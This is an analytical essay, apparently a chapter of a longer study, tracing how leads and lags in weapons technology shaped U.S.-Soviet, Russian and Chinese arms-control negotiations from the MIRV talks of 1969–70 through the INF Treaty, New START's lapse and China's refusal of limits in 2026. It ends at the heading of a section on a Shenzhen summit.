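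Nixon did not let his delegation raise MIRVs in the first round of talks in 1969, nor did the Soviet delegation raise them. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The United States then proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970, and the Soviet Union replied with its own.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
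| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal would have preserved the American lead. The United States had already tested MIRVs, so it could have kept making and storing them. The Soviet Union, barred from testing, could not have developed a reliable one. If the treaty had collapsed, the United States could have put its stored warheads on missiles while the Soviet Union was only starting its tests. This is the danger of breakout, a sudden move beyond an agreement's limits before others can respond.

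The Soviet proposal would have ended the American lead. Soviet engineers could have tested until they knew as much as the Americans, while the United States could not have built or deployed the weapons it had already developed. Washington also could not have checked Soviet compliance, because testing, which the proposal allowed, was the only activity that satellites and radar could see.

Kissinger's side later blamed Moscow for the failure. *Special SALT BriefNotes* says the Soviet Union in effect rejected limits by proposing to ban activities that nobody could verify without inspectors. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger demanded on-site inspection and left production out of the ban so that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger's own scientific advisers and an outside committee under John McCloy both thought the United States could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. If Kieninger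 is right, the Soviet refusal in 1970 is little evidence of whether Moscow would have accepted a fair offer.

The obvious compromise was to ban testing, production and deployment together. An American participant told WGBH that the delegation asked only to add a production ban to the American proposal, and Washington refused. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, but senior Soviet officials told him they thought stopping the weapon was worth that disadvantage and believed their government would have accepted a test ban.

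That would be an important exception to the idea that trailing states refuse any limit that preserves a rival's lead, but the evidence for it is second-hand. The officials were guessing what their leaders would have decided, and Kissinger did not believe that Moscow was ready for a ban. Kieninger adds that Moscow would no longer accept a ban on test flights alone after the Americans completed their tests in the summer of 1970. Still, the speaker fairly complains that Kissinger could have found out by making the offer.

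### Why the superpowers limited one technology and not the other

Weber (2014) compares the two cases in *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control*, with a chapter on each. He asks how two rivals came to cooperate on limiting their central weapons, and he extends Robert Axelrod's game theory. Axelrod found that cooperation between players who meet repeatedly can last if each rewards the other's restraint and answers its defections in kind.

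To trade limits on a weapon, each country needs something to give up. Both had this in missile defence, where the Soviet Union had a system around Moscow and the United States planned a larger one. But the Soviet Union had no tested MIRV, and could offer only to stop a programme that still lagged behind the American one. Smith saw a possible trade between different weapons. He told Kissinger in November 1969 that suspending MIRV tests might be the only thing Moscow would consider a fair exchange for halting its missile build-up, but Nixon never offered that trade.

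The ABM and MIRV cases differed in other ways besides the American lead. ABM radars stayed visible after construction, while the easy way to verify a MIRV ban disappeared within about two years of the first test. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower, whereas the Safeguard ABM system was expensive and unpopular in the Senate. The lead's clearest effect was to make the United States unwilling to compromise. In October 1969 Nixon called MIRVs the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

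### The Soviet Union catches up

Nixon and Kissinger expected the advantage to last. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would stay ahead in warheads throughout the Interim Agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs, and some American intelligence forecasts projected as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

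By the spring of 1973, Kissinger wanted the limit on MIRVs that he had avoided in 1970. That spring, his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options, including a total freeze and a ban on MIRVs for the heaviest ICBMs. The freeze would have kept the Soviet Union from acquiring any MIRVs, but Kissinger predicted that Moscow would respond with an equally one-sided demand, such as that the United States dismantle its own. The ban would still have allowed the Soviet Union to put MIRVs on 1,100 lighter ICBMs.

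Nixon proposed a freeze on land-based MIRVs. The United States would have 350 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union would have none, although it would keep its larger total number of missiles. Brezhnev flatly rejected the proposal in May. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

In March 1974 Kissinger tried again, offering the Soviet Union more launchers in exchange for fewer MIRVs. Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. He got them that November in Vladivostok, where he and President Gerald Ford agreed that each country could have 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped a long-standing demand for compensation for American nuclear forces based in Europe. His reasons are not entirely clear, but he may have wanted to help Ford against critics at home. Still, the Soviet Union had acted similarly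 on launchers, refusing a freeze that would have kept it behind and later accepting limits near equality.

Equal limits came too late to prevent competition in MIRVs. A month before Vladivostok, Kissinger (1974) warned in a paper for the National Security Council that equal numbers of launchers could still leave a "massive technological arms race" in features such as MIRVs. The Soviet Union had no missiles with MIRVs when SALT began, and the Vladivostok agreement allowed each side to have many.

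Disputes over a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles delayed a full treaty, SALT II, until June 1979. According to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, the treaty's American opponents argued that Soviet MIRVs had made American ICBMs vulnerable. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

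## 1980–1991: missile defence, new missiles and the acceptance of on-site inspection

The SALT agreements covered missiles and bombers that could reach one superpower from the other. They left out the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit most of Western Europe. The Soviet Union began deploying it in the second half of the 1970s, when NATO had no comparable land-based missile in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev later said a few party secretaries and the defence minister chose the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

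On 12 December 1979 NATO responded by announcing that the United States would put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and by offering talks that could make them unnecessary. NATO was openly using the missiles as a bargaining chip four years before they were due to be deployed. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which he would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow would have had to destroy weapons it already had in return for the cancellation of American ones that were not yet in place, and it refused. The American officials who drafted the offer seem to have expected a refusal.

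The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Soviet leaders thought the Pershing II could kill them before they could order a reply. American specialists said it lacked the range and accuracy, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. At first the deployment reduced negotiation, much as Holloway's account of Stalin would suggest. Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired".

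### SDI and the return to talks

In November 1984 Moscow agreed to return to negotiations, and talks opened in Geneva the following March. The American missiles were still arriving, so the walkout had failed and the Soviet Union had dropped its condition for talking. Advocates of negotiating from strength can fairly cite this as evidence.

Some also credit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Reagan announced on 23 March 1983. SDI was a research programme on systems, many of them based in space, for destroying Soviet missiles in flight. It gave the United States an expected lead rather than an actual one, because nobody knew whether the technology would work.

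Even a poor American missile defence could worry Moscow, because it might stop the Soviet warheads that survived an American first strike. A defence able to stop 500 warheads would hardly matter against an attack by 6,000, but it could stop the whole Soviet reply if a first strike had left only 500. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences in 1983.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, uses Kataev's papers to examine how Moscow responded to SDI. He found that Soviet leaders and planners took little specific account of it until about 1985, after they had agreed to return to Geneva. They did insist that the new talks cover space weapons, and Washington gave way on this. But Podvig traces the demand to an older belief that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build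 defences.

He adds that if Moscow's main aim had been to limit SDI, it would have offered something on missiles, but its positions had barely changed since 1983. This counts against the idea that SDI had already made the Soviet Union more accommodating, though it is not conclusive, because a government may also offer nothing for fear of inviting further demands.

### What the expected lead did to Soviet policy

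The first large Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) came in July 1985, when the leadership approved two big research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other mainly on space weapons. They were meant to give the country the technology to deploy a layered defence by 1995 if it needed one. Most of the projects predated SDI, and the defence industry used SDI to get money for them.

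Soviet experts did not think the Americans were close to success. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. A 1986 Soviet background paper, which Holloway published in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, put full deployment of space-based defences after 2010. The paper judged that the two countries were about equal in ground-based defence, but that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defence because its computers, optics and sensors were worse. It acknowledged that its information about some American weapons might be exaggerated.

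The same paper shows how an expected lead can affect a proposal for a limit. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests on its own in 1985, while the United States had gone on testing, partly to develop X-ray lasers for missile defence. If Washington would not join the moratorium at once, the paper suggested proposing a ban that would start a year or two later, so that Soviet scientists could test quickly and catch up. It also opposed limiting tests to less than ten kilotons, because the United States' better computers would then give it a larger advantage. A trailing state would be expected to behave this way if it feared that a limit would preserve its rival's lead, but Gorbachev did not adopt this approach at the summit.

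### Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, beginning with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also wanted a ban on space weapons. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive.

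Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had started work on the plan in secret the previous spring. Some of those involved expected Washington to refuse it, much as the drafters of Reagan's zero option had expected Moscow to refuse theirs. If Washington accepted, the Soviet Union would be rid of the Pershing II and keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev, however, took the plan seriously.

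Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. A few days earlier, Gorbachev had told the Politburo that without an agreement the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength". He offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and he stopped asking for British and French forces to be counted. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, and he wanted SDI confined to the laboratory.

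At Reykjavik, Reagan accepted Gorbachev's demand that both sides stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but he refused to confine missile defence testing to the laboratory. His last offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, allowed "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty" to continue. His administration already interpreted the treaty broadly enough to permit tests in space, so this wording did little to resolve the dispute over testing.

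Missile defence stopped Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing at Reykjavik on the deepest cuts either had ever discussed, although nobody had built such a system and Soviet experts doubted that one would work soon. The obstacle was a commitment problem. Over ten years the Soviet Union would give up the missiles it needed to overwhelm a defence, and the United States would then be free to deploy one. Reagan promised to share the technology, but Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share milking machines. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that Gorbachev's adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American delegation that its terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

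Each government blamed the other. Soviet spokesmen said they had asked Reagan only to keep SDI a research effort for ten years, not to renounce it, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Reagan said he and Gorbachev had agreed in November 1985 to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he calls it a major step backward for the Soviets to tie those missiles to every other issue in order to kill SDI.

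### Untying the package

Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would negotiate on the whole package or nothing. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, a set of working notes, gives his reasons. He thought the Americans had expected Soviet economic troubles to make him accept their terms, and hoped to gain military superiority through SDI. Yegor Ligachev said he had considered a separate deal on the missiles in Europe but decided against it, and insisted that the Soviet compromises had not come from American pressure. The KGB chief, Viktor Chebrikov, said Americans respected only strength. Like Stalin in 1945, the Soviet leaders worried in private about seeming to yield.

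Their position lasted about four months. By 30 October Gorbachev was ready to allow SDI tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, though not in space. In mid-February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued publicly for a separate missile agreement. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, wrote to Gorbachev that he needed a separate agreement soon if he wanted a larger one before Reagan left office.

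The Politburo agreed the next day. Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet head of state, had said in October that keeping the proposals linked was as necessary as air. He now suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, which he called a step backwards, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February without any concession from Reagan on SDI.

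Gorbachev made another concession in April. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted the treaty to cover the SS-23, a new Soviet missile tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. He said the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed after keeping Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot had flown through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square.

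The concession was smaller than it looked. Soviet leaders were accepting the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control, but some of their officials still wanted to hide a missile's range from the Americans. A Soviet paper from that October put the range of a modified SS-23 at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling them.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), more than twice as many as the United States, which destroyed 846 (677 and 169).

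### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

The first binding step came in September 1986, before Reykjavik, when 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed to give notice of large military exercises in Europe and to let other states inspect them. A government could not refuse an inspection and had to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The risk was modest, because the inspectors would see troops on exercise, not missile bases. But Soviet negotiators, who had insisted on a veto over test-ban inspections in 1958, now accepted inspections of their own army without one.

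The Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986 may have made the Soviet government more willing to accept on-site inspection. Its early secrecy about the accident badly damaged its standing at home and abroad, and the fallout made the dangers of nuclear war more concrete. But Gorbachev had already offered on-site inspection in his abolition plan that January, so the accident can only have reinforced a change in policy that was under way.

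In March 1987 Soviet negotiators went much further and supported inspections "anytime, anywhere". In one passage Savranskaya and Blanton describe this as a Soviet proposal, and in another as an American proposal that Moscow accepted. A CIA-released chronology of the talks lists an American draft treaty of 4 March with verification provisions, so Washington had probably asked first. Either way, the Soviet position soon went beyond what the United States would accept.

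American intelligence agencies and weapons contractors did not want Soviet inspectors to be free to enter any building they chose. Once Moscow agreed to intrusive inspection, Washington had to consider what it would have to show, and it cut back its demands. It also did so because a treaty that abolished these missiles everywhere needed less inspection than one that let each side keep some, since any missile found would be a violation. Still, American governments had risked little by demanding very intrusive inspection as long as they could count on the Soviets to refuse. Kissinger may have counted on such a refusal over MIRVs in 1970.

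The treaty allowed inspectors to visit only sites on an agreed list and to monitor one factory in each country continuously. It took effect on 1 June 1988.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted missiles and launchers against each side's declaration | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles | Until the last ones went in 1991 |
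| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of the scheduled end of that activity |
| Short-notice | Visited current and former missile sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Continuous monitoring | Checked what left a missile factory | For up to 13 years |

The two sides monitored factories because the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, looked like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors were stationed at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25, and Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Soviet negotiators had rejected any such permanent foreign presence in 1947. But the treaty gave neither side the right to search for missiles at undeclared sites, which was closer to the old Soviet position.

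The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, extended inspection to weapons that both countries would keep. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It provided for 12 types of inspection and for continuous monitoring at missile plants. In one type of inspection, inspectors chose a missile and looked at its front end to check that it carried no more warheads than declared, which satellites could not do. The owner could cover the warheads to hide their design.

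Rough parity made inspection safer for Moscow than it would have been under Khrushchev, who had a small force to hide. But the Soviet Union had had rough parity for about 15 years before it accepted inspectors on this scale. More recently, its leadership had come to fear an attack less. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev saw no risk in disarming, because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". A government that believes this loses much less when inspectors learn where its weapons are. The INF Treaty reduced the danger further, since most of what the inspectors saw was about to be destroyed.

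### Did strength bring agreement?

The argument that an American lead made Moscow more willing to negotiate is much stronger for the missiles in Europe than for SDI, though its supporters often treat the two as one policy. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* recounts that Gorbachev called the Pershing II a gun "pressed to our temple" and told his aides to keep in mind the task of getting it out of Europe. In 1987 he accepted a version of the zero option that Moscow had refused before the deployment. Supporters of the deal in the Soviet military thought the unequal numbers were worth accepting because the Pershing II could reach its targets so quickly. The United States was willing to trade away a real weapon that Moscow feared.

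Reagan never traded SDI away. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, always felt that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. On this view, SDI confronted Moscow with a technological race it could not afford. Podvig thinks SDI was an impediment, and the order of events supports him. SDI held up the missile treaty after Reykjavik until Moscow stopped asking for limits on the programme. The Soviet Union later signed START without such limits too. If the Soviet cuts had been meant in exchange for limits on SDI, one would not expect Moscow to have made them without getting any.

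Gorbachev's remark about an arms race beyond Soviet strength gives the economic argument some support. Yet a week later he told the Politburo not to touch the defence budget, and Podvig finds no sign that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added much to military spending. Gorbachev seems to have feared the cost of the next round of the arms race more than that of the present one. Economic weakness gave him a reason to want agreements, but his predecessors had faced it too without changing their position.

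Before Reykjavik, Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that the country could avoid the race because decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply. Engineers could also shorten the time a missile's engines burned, or spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot. One programme for attacking SDI's satellites would have cost less than one per cent as much as the main Soviet space-weapons programme. Podvig thinks such plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts.

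The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Gorbachev already had the scientists' advice when he refused to give way at Reykjavik, and the government approved the detailed countermeasures in August 1987, nearly six months after he had untied the package. The advice probably made untying it easier to defend, but cannot explain why he did so in February. Yakovlev's point about Reagan's remaining time in office explains the timing better.

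Gorbachev himself accounts for more of the change in the Soviet position than the missiles, SDI or the economy. From November 1983 until he took office 16 months later, the Soviet Union faced the same missiles, the same plans for SDI and much the same economic trouble, but it made no important concession beyond agreeing to resume talks. American pressure was therefore not enough to produce the INF Treaty. It is harder to say whether that pressure was necessary, because Gorbachev never governed without it. He might have sought deep cuts anyway, since the General Staff had concluded in the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe. But without the Pershing II, the United States would have had much less to offer him in return for the SS-20.

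## 1992–2026: Russia's withdrawal from inspection and China's refusal of limits

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept enough nuclear weapons for rough parity with the United States but fell far behind in conventional forces. In Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999, American forces showed that they could hit fixed targets accurately with conventional weapons.

Russian officials have since worried that accurate American conventional missiles might destroy part of Russia's nuclear force, and that American missile defences might then stop whatever Russia fired back. Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists both among the main dangers to the country. China has the same worry about its own, much smaller nuclear force.

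### After the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He said the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

On 14 June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Multiple warheads are one of the cheapest ways to overwhelm a missile defence, so Russia had a good reason to keep them once the United States was free to build such a defence. Russia did accept other limits. Three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to cut its deployed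 strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty had no verification system of its own, though START inspections continued until December 2009.

The missile defence that the United States then built was small. By the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia had about 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russia's objections therefore make more sense as a response to a lead it expected the United States to gain. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He may have been giving older projects a new justification, since work on the glider began in Soviet times.

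In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had said that defences of American territory were meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and that the United States relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order covered attacks by major powers too. It called for interceptors in space and for ways to destroy missiles before launch. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system within his term. Earlier that month, China and Russia had called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement.

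Nobody knows how well Golden Dome would work, but as with SDI, even a poor defence could matter against a retaliation weakened by a first strike. This danger is more realistic for China than for Russia.

### How New START worked

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia accepted these limits and inspections when the United States was already ahead in missile defence and precision weapons. In return, it got a line in the preamble recognising the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia stated separately that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces.

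Twice a year, each country gave the other a database that listed its missiles, launchers and bombers by type and base, with an identification number for each missile and bomber. Between these exchanges, the two governments notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, usually within five days.

Inspectors then checked the declarations. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its covered warheads, as they had under START.

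This small sample could deter large-scale cheating because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random choices would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring, as under earlier treaties. The permanent American monitoring at the Votkinsk factory had ended with START, and New START did not restore it.

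By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the US State Department.

### Russia stops the inspections

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. It said that Western sanctions and airspace closures kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, which the US government denied.

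On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He complained that the United States and its allies were asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites even though they wanted to defeat Russia and had helped Ukraine attack its strategic bomber bases. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications, and the United States later did the same. But the Russian foreign ministry promised that Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

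Putin's complaint about the bomber bases is a version of the transparency-security trade-off. Ukrainian drones had struck one of them, Engels, in December 2022. But Engels was visible on commercial satellite images, so inspectors would have told an attacker little about where to aim, though they might have learned more about the condition of the aircraft. Putin had a stronger case for refusing to do an enemy a favour than for protecting secrets.

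### The war or the military balance?

The American leads in missile defence and precision weapons cannot easily explain why Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022, because Russia had accepted inspectors in 2010 and extended the treaty in 2021 despite those leads. What had changed since the extension was the invasion of Ukraine and the Western response.

Russia and the United States also still had nearly equal strategic nuclear forces. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. This near-parity helps explain why Russia kept to the limits after shutting out inspectors. The limits held its main rival to a similar number, and Russia could watch American missile fields from space.

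Russia's conduct suggests that being behind in conventional weapons made it less willing to accept inspections of them. In December 2007 it suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other arms and provided for inspections. By then NATO had admitted many of Moscow's former allies and was much stronger than Russia in conventional forces. Less than three years later, Russia agreed with the United States on inspections of nuclear forces, in which the two were roughly equal. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments were on better terms in 2010, and Russia had other complaints about the conventional treaty.

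The war and the military balance are also linked. Heavy losses in Ukraine may have made Russia more reliant on nuclear weapons and less willing to disclose information about them. Moscow also used arms control as leverage, and in late 2023 it rejected an American proposal to discuss nuclear limits separately from the war. The United States had held three strategic stability meetings with Russia under President Joe Biden before breaking off the dialogue after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The war therefore best explains why inspections stopped, while the military balance better explains what Russia wants any new agreement to cover.

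### The end of the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too, but he did not offer to readmit inspectors. Trump turned him down and let the treaty expire in February 2026 without trying to negotiate a replacement, as Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

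After Russia had ended the inspections, the United States chose to end the limits, more because of China's arsenal than Russia's. If China keeps building weapons, a limit that keeps the United States equal to Russia will leave it with fewer weapons than Russia and China combined.

### China's case for going last

China has rejected Trump's idea of three-way negotiations since 2019 and proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). On 16 October 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Chinese nuclear forces were not in the same class as American and Russian ones, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). She added that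 the United States, with its huge arsenal, had a special duty to disarm first.

China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that China has more than 600, and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose estimates come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, put Russia's total at about 5,420 in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The largest totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 5,177 American warheads in January 2025, but only about 3,700 were available to the military. By that narrower count, the United States still had about six times as many as China.

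The effect of a limit on China depends heavily on its form, as this table shows with rounded totals.

| Possible agreement | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three freeze | 5,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| All three cut by half | 2,500 | 2,700 | 300 |
| The United States and Russia each cut 2,000, and China stops building | 3,000 | 3,400 | 600 |
| All three accept a ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |

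A freeze would lock China into a smaller force than its rivals', as the American proposal of 1964 would have done to the Soviet Union. Equal percentage cuts look fair and would narrow the gap in numbers, but they would make China's force easier for an attacker to destroy. A common ceiling would suit China best and require the largest concessions from the United States and Russia.

Trump told Fox News on 19 November that China had answered his requests by asking whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. He was describing private exchanges loosely, so this may not be a formal offer. If it is close to the Chinese position, Beijing is asking for less than equality, since the United States would still have about 1,700 usable warheads. Even this was too much for Trump, who told Reuters after the summit that giving up half of the arsenal was "hard to do psychologically".

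### Why counting can expose a small force

China could reply that inspection is more dangerous for it than for a large nuclear power, even under identical rules. Suppose a country has 100 missiles spread among 300 silos, and outsiders cannot tell which silos are full. An enemy attacks with 200 warheads, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the enemy fires one warhead at each of 200 silos chosen at random, it will destroy about 60 missiles and leave 40. If inspectors have identified the full silos, it can fire two warheads at each missile and leave about one.

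A country with 1,000 missiles in 3,000 silos would lose much less from the same disclosure. About 940 missiles would survive the attack if the enemy lacked the information, and about 820 would survive if the enemy had it, because the enemy would run out of warheads either way.

| | Missiles left if the full silos are secret | Missiles left if the full silos are known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles in 300 silos | 40 | 1 |
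| 1,000 missiles in 3,000 silos | 940 | 820 |

Missile defence makes the difference larger. A shield able to stop 20 missiles might stop a single surviving missile, but would be of limited use against 40 and could do little against 820. The example is plausible because in 2021 analysts using satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in China and could not tell how many would hold missiles.

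The argument explains why China would refuse some kinds of inspection better than it explains why China would refuse all transparency. China could publish the size of its stockpile, as the United States has done. An enemy would learn something from a total, and Khrushchev refused to give one in 1962, but the enemy could not use it to locate and target the weapons. China could also keep more missiles on trucks and submarines, whose positions inspectors need not know.

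China's fear that inspections would expose its arsenal should also ease as the arsenal grows. If Beijing still refuses inspectors when it has well over 1,000 warheads and a reliable nuclear force at sea, the vulnerability of a small arsenal will be a weak explanation for its refusal.

### The American reply

The US government responds that China is using its smaller arsenal as an excuse to expand in secret. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress describes a "massive nuclear expansion" from about 200 warheads at the start of the decade to a planned 1,000 or more by 2030. It also criticises Beijing for showing no willingness to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to *В Пекине призвали к ядерному разоружению* in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, which cites Bloomberg. American officials have also accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and the two governments have met quietly this year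 to discuss the accusation.

The complaint about risk reduction is the strongest part of the American case, because some risk-reduction measures would reveal almost nothing. A government can give notice of a missile test, for example, without exposing its silos. China has an agreement with Russia to give such notice but none with the United States, though it voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. If exposure were the only problem, China should be willing to sign the same agreement with the United States. Its refusal seems to have more to do with its relations with Washington.

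American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined a follow-up meeting and blamed American arms transfers to Taiwan. Like Russia over Ukraine, it was withholding talks on nuclear weapons because of a separate dispute.

China's buildup is harder to interpret. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* reports that China is adding about 100 warheads a year. At that rate, it would need about 30 years to match the roughly 3,700 usable American warheads. If China intends to negotiate only at equality, talks are unlikely soon. If it wants only enough weapons for some to survive an attack and get past American defences, it could be ready much earlier, though Golden Dome would raise the number it thinks it needs.

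### Strength and respect

Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Beijing's reasons are more political than military. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argues that Chinese leaders see American hostility as an attempt to hold back a rising China. They expect Washington to accept their country's position only when China has become too strong to contain, and they see a larger nuclear arsenal as a sign of that strength.

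Stalin thought concessions would show the Americans their pressure was working. The leaders Zhao describes hold a more hopeful version of this belief, expecting strength to bring better treatment as well as prevent worse. Either belief gives a government reason to delay concessions while it is behind.

Zhao's account also suggests why Washington finds it so hard to respond. Chinese leaders can take an increase in American weapons as proof of hostility, but if the United States becomes more accommodating, they can conclude that their own build-up is working. It is unclear how many warheads a country would need to earn enough respect.

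But Zhao has to infer what Xi Jinping and his colleagues believe, because they deliberate in secret. Fear of a disarming strike could have led them to build the same silos. The United States could test the two explanations by offering real limits on missile defence, which it has not done. A government worried mainly about the survival of its force should respond to such an offer, while one that mainly wanted recognition might not unless it also got a political settlement.

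### The Shenzhen summit

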